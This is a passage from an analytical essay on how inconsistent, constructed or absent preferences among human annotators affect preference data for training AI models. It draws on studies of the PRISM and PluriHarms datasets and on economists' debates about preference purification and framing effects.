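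Ratings of AI answers can be just as arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello", a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

### Preferences made during the question

People can also form a preference while answering. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) draws this conclusion partly from preference reversals, in which equivalent ways of asking produce different rankings. For example, someone may choose A over B but give B the higher rating. An annotator could therefore give opposite labels to a project that collects comparisons and one that builds pairs from separate ratings. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if rankings depend on how the question is asked.

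Ghafouri and colleagues describe a chatbot that answered neutrally when a user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model. One annotator rated the answer 87 and later rated it 54. It may have seemed balanced to her the first time and evasive the second. Unlike the ratings of the greeting, each of these ratings could have a reason she would endorse.

### Different readings of "helpful"

Suppose a user writes that she has just failed her third driving test. One answer explains how to correct the most common faults, and the other consoles her. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks the first, while one who takes it to mean supportive picks the second. The two may still agree about which answer is more informative and which is more comforting.

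Each annotator would probably make the same choice again a month later, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem, but interviewing them about how they understood the instructions might. A developer could also look for questions that two groups answer differently even though their answers to related questions match. If the word "helpful" is the cause, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the instructions. Training a separate model for each annotator instead would preserve a misunderstanding as if it were a difference in values.

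### Sorting and testing responses

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types. The table's last column shows how they classified 44 inconsistent pairs of ratings from PRISM, the public dataset Raj used to test PEBS.

| Response type | What lies behind it | Suggested handling | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Remove it or reduce its weight | 25 |
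| Constructed preference | A judgment based on whatever stands out at the time | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or another fault in the measurement | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still forming | Use it for training | 1 |

A developer can test an annotator's consistency by repeating or rewording questions, reversing the order of the answer options, or asking several questions about the same underlying value. Answers that change over time suggest non-attitudes, and answers that change with the wording suggest constructed preferences. Answers that change with the order of the options suggest that the annotator is taking shortcuts.

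In the formal version of the framework, an annotator either prefers one answer or has no preference, and a real preference should produce the same response almost every time. The Bradley–Terry model, however, allows for slight preferences. An annotator who prefers A by 0.3 in log-odds picks it 57% of the time, so two of her votes on the same pair match only 51% of the time. Her results on a repeat test could easily look like those of someone with no preference.

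In each of the 44 PRISM cases, an annotator scored the same answer from the same model twice, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points and by 35 on average. In one case, the model had only repeated the user's message, and the annotator rated this 47 once and 1 another time. The researchers counted it as an artefact because she had probably not read the answer properly the first time.

They read the cases and classified them partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, so ratings of greetings counted as non-attitudes almost by definition. They looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the counts don't show how common each type is in PRISM as a whole. The listed matching steps don't cover the earlier conversation or any other answers on the screen, either of which could reasonably change a score.

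The paper also gives a broader but weaker estimate, that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of pairs with similar prompts. It appears to match pairs by prompt alone, so it could count an annotator as inconsistent for scoring a good answer higher than a bad one.

### The effect of wording

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. No request appears twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of them to be the same request in different words.

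| Subject of the request | Average rating, wording A | Average rating, wording B | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, large differences between individual ratings almost cancelled out, as noise would. For the reactor, wording A got clearly higher ratings on average, and one annotator rated A 100 and B 0. The wording may have biased the ratings, but the two requests may not be equivalent to every reader. Wording A asks how to increase reactivity while ignoring alarms, and wording B asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some annotators may have seen maximising power as a more innocent aim.

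In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request worse than the other. In 8% of cases, annotators rated the worse request at least 15 points lower. One annotator gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. To separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation in ratings, the researchers would also need ratings of identical requests, which PluriHarms doesn't have.

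### What filtering removes

The paper's most striking claim is about removing inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. These results don't come from the reworded pairs. The researchers used language models to sort the requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and then computed for each annotator and theme

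inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across the whole dataset.

But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of thousands of requests at 11 levels of harm, then selected a final set that covers the whole range. Suppose one annotator rates five privacy requests at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in line with their levels of harm, while a colleague rates all five at 85. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the first annotator has a ratio of 1 and the colleague has a ratio of 0. A developer who relied on this measure would remove the annotator who made finer distinctions.

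This may also explain why annotators with low ratios gave higher ratings. Annotators who consider whole topics harmful will give high ratings to borderline requests on those topics, even if everyone else's views are stable.

The headline figures also overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the difference between the half of annotators with lower ratios and the half with higher ones, so removing the inconsistent half raises the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. To study verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority's view, using a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. Verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 requests when they drew only from the consistent half and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. If so, removing inconsistent annotators would change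 11% of verdicts. Many of the requests are borderline and could change verdict with almost any change of annotators, so removing a random half would be a useful comparison.

Filtering assumes that inconsistent responses carry no information about what people want. If the result is supposed to represent everyone, it also assumes that the remaining annotators can speak for those removed. The removed annotators gave more permissive ratings on average, which is a reason for doubt. If they sincerely thought the requests were less harmful, filtering has excluded a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

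### Why separate models don't solve the problem

Fitting a separate model to each annotator avoids treating the majority's taste as the truth, but each model still assigns its annotator a preference on every pair. Suppose an annotator has settled preferences on half the pairs, where her votes match her preference 95% of the time, and guesses on the rest. A single reliability for her would be about 0.73, which is too low for the pairs where she has a preference and too high for the others.

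Shrinkage can make it harder to notice that an annotator has no settled preference. When her votes show no pattern, shrinkage moves her estimate toward the group average, so the model assigns her a preference that other people hold. A jury model would then count that preference as her vote.

Converse found that people had settled views on some issues but not others, so someone who cared about racial policy might have no opinion on foreign aid. In PluriHarms, differences between annotators accounted for 11% of the unexplained variation in the inconsistency ratio, while differences between themes accounted for 51%. Themes may have mattered partly because the requests in some themes varied more in harm than those in others. Age, education and political views predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for inconsistent annotators in advance.

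A developer could add a parameter for every combination of annotator and topic. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a model is possible, but argue that it would treat the four response types as different amounts of noise, when each type calls for a different remedy. The model also couldn't distinguish the types from one label per pair, however many parameters it had.

### Recovering a rational self

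Economists face a similar problem when they use people's choices to judge what is good for those people. In one experiment, researchers offered some students a choice between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked how much they would sell it for. Students in both groups would leave with either the mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is wrong.

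*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises a practice common among economists, who treat such inconsistency as a mistake and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without it. In one proposal, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. A statistician fits a model to these answers with parameters for loss aversion and distorted probabilities, sets the parameters to the values a perfectly rational person would have, and uses the result to choose the treatment.

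BA-DPO similarly fits a bias for each annotator and then discards it. Horter and colleagues' method also assumes a true preference behind each biased label.

Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. With perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control, Joe would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but he might still be unable to work out by reasoning how to weigh enjoyment against health. If so, he would make no mistake by taking whichever is more prominent.

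An annotator may be in the same situation when she compares a warm answer with a brisk one. If she picks whichever appears on the left, randomising the order splits her choices evenly between the two. This removes the effect of position, but it doesn't uncover a preference she had all along.

Infante and colleagues do not object to a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor who needs consistent preferences to use a decision model can adjust the patient's answers to fit the model without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. Huang and colleagues make a similarly modest claim when they describe their hidden label as a "statistical estimator".

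### Correcting choices without an inner agent

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) avoids assuming an inner agent by using a rule that never overrules a person's choices. Roughly, A is better than B for someone only if she never chooses B when A is available, so Joe's cake and fruit would stay unranked. The paper also allows economists to set aside choices made when something impaired a person's attention or understanding. A developer following this rule would record a preference for A only if the annotator chose it in both positions and under every wording.

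Taken literally, the rule is too strict for annotation. An annotator who clicks the wrong button 2% of the time has a 33% chance of making at least one such mistake when shown a pair 20 times, and under the rule one mistake is enough to discard a clear preference. The rule also gives the developer no ranking for contested pairs, even though the policy still has to give an answer.

Goldin and Reck (2018) take a statistical approach in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*. Suppose 80% of annotators favour a detailed answer when asked which answer is better, but only 40% do when asked which is worse. If no one favours the detailed answer only when asked which is worse, then 40% favour it under both questions, 20% reject it under both, and 40% switch. Two thirds of the consistent annotators therefore prefer the detailed answer.

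The share for the whole group could be from 40% to 80%, even if we assume that the people who switch have a preference. Goldin and Reck explain that recovering a population's preferences requires knowing how those preferences are related to people's sensitivity to framing. Developers assume the two are unrelated when they apply the two-thirds figure to everyone, or when they remove inconsistent annotators and treat the rest as representative.

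In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends purification. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and argues that structural rationality doesn't require an inner agent. For example, if an annotator says she cares most about accuracy but chooses an answer she knows is false, we can see that her attitudes conflict without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her.

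### When a 75% tendency is a real preference

An annotator who chooses A 75% of the time may have a weak preference for it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a developer can reasonably train on such a preference when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. But a 75% share of the votes can also have other causes. The table compares four groups of annotators that each give A 75% of their votes, with half the votes cast under each of two wordings of the question. It shows how often an annotator's two votes on the same pair would match in each group.

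| Source of the 75% | Match, same wording | Match, different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Half always pick A and half guess | 75% | 75% |
| Three quarters always pick A and a quarter always pick B | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone picks A under one wording and guesses under the other | 75% | 50% |

A single round of voting couldn't distinguish these groups, but repeating questions in both the same and different wording could. The results would be much clearer for a group than for an individual. With 20 repeated pairs, one annotator's match rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so 62.5% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing.

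Even if the preference for A is real, ordinary training doesn't keep it weak. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the policy's odds of giving A rather than B by about 59,000, so an annotator who prefers B a quarter of the time would almost never see B.

### Errors by the annotator's own standards

We can justify some corrections without assuming that the annotator has a hidden preference, because she accepts the standard her answer violates. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a detailed event more probable than a simpler event that includes it. An annotator might think a company is more likely to "lose sales because a rival cuts its prices" than to "lose sales". That can't be right, because every case of the first is also a case of the second. If she wants accurate probabilities and understands the argument, she has reason to change her answer.

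Infante and colleagues accept corrections of this kind. Consumers often fail to choose the cheapest of several tariffs for the same energy, and calling this a mistake seems reasonable because the tariffs can be ranked by price, however anyone perceives them. Infante and colleagues see no similar ranking for an apple and a chocolate bar. Whether a label is mistaken also depends on the question the annotator was answering, since someone who wrongly thinks the detailed forecast is more probable may still have good reason to find it more useful.

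Even when a person's choices conflict by her own standards, those standards may not determine which choice to change. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. These two preferences together violated the axioms of his own theory of rational choice.

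Savage then imagined the gambles as lotteries with 100 tickets. In both choices, the options differed only on the same 11 tickets, which offered either $500,000 for certain or a ten in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He found that he preferred the certain money, reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues point out that his axioms required him to change one of the choices, but that different reasoning might have led him to change the other. A statistician with only his original choices could not have inferred which one he would keep.

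### Asking for a considered judgment

A developer who wants an annotator's considered judgment can ask for it. In the South Pole example, the developer would show the teacher the two answers again when she is rested, point out the mistake about Scott's party, and let her choose. The economists who proposed the correction for the unconscious patient also preferred to interview people about their inconsistent answers when possible.

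Repeating some questions would show where such interviews are most needed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. At 50 cents a label, 500 repeats would add $250 to the cost of a project with 10,000 labels. But they also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, and 5% of the average MultiPref annotator's 184 votes is only nine. Many projects would have to repeat a larger share or have fewer people label more items each. An "unsure" option, with no penalty for using it, would let annotators say when they have no preference.

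Reflection can itself create a preference. The order in which an interviewer raises considerations could change the verdict, much as Hosking and colleagues' checklist changed annotators' scores. To test this, the developer could present the same arguments to two random groups in opposite orders. If the groups reach similar verdicts, the order probably didn't determine them. If an annotator is still undecided after hearing both sides, "no preference" is the accurate label, and the developer needs another basis for choosing which answer the policy should give.
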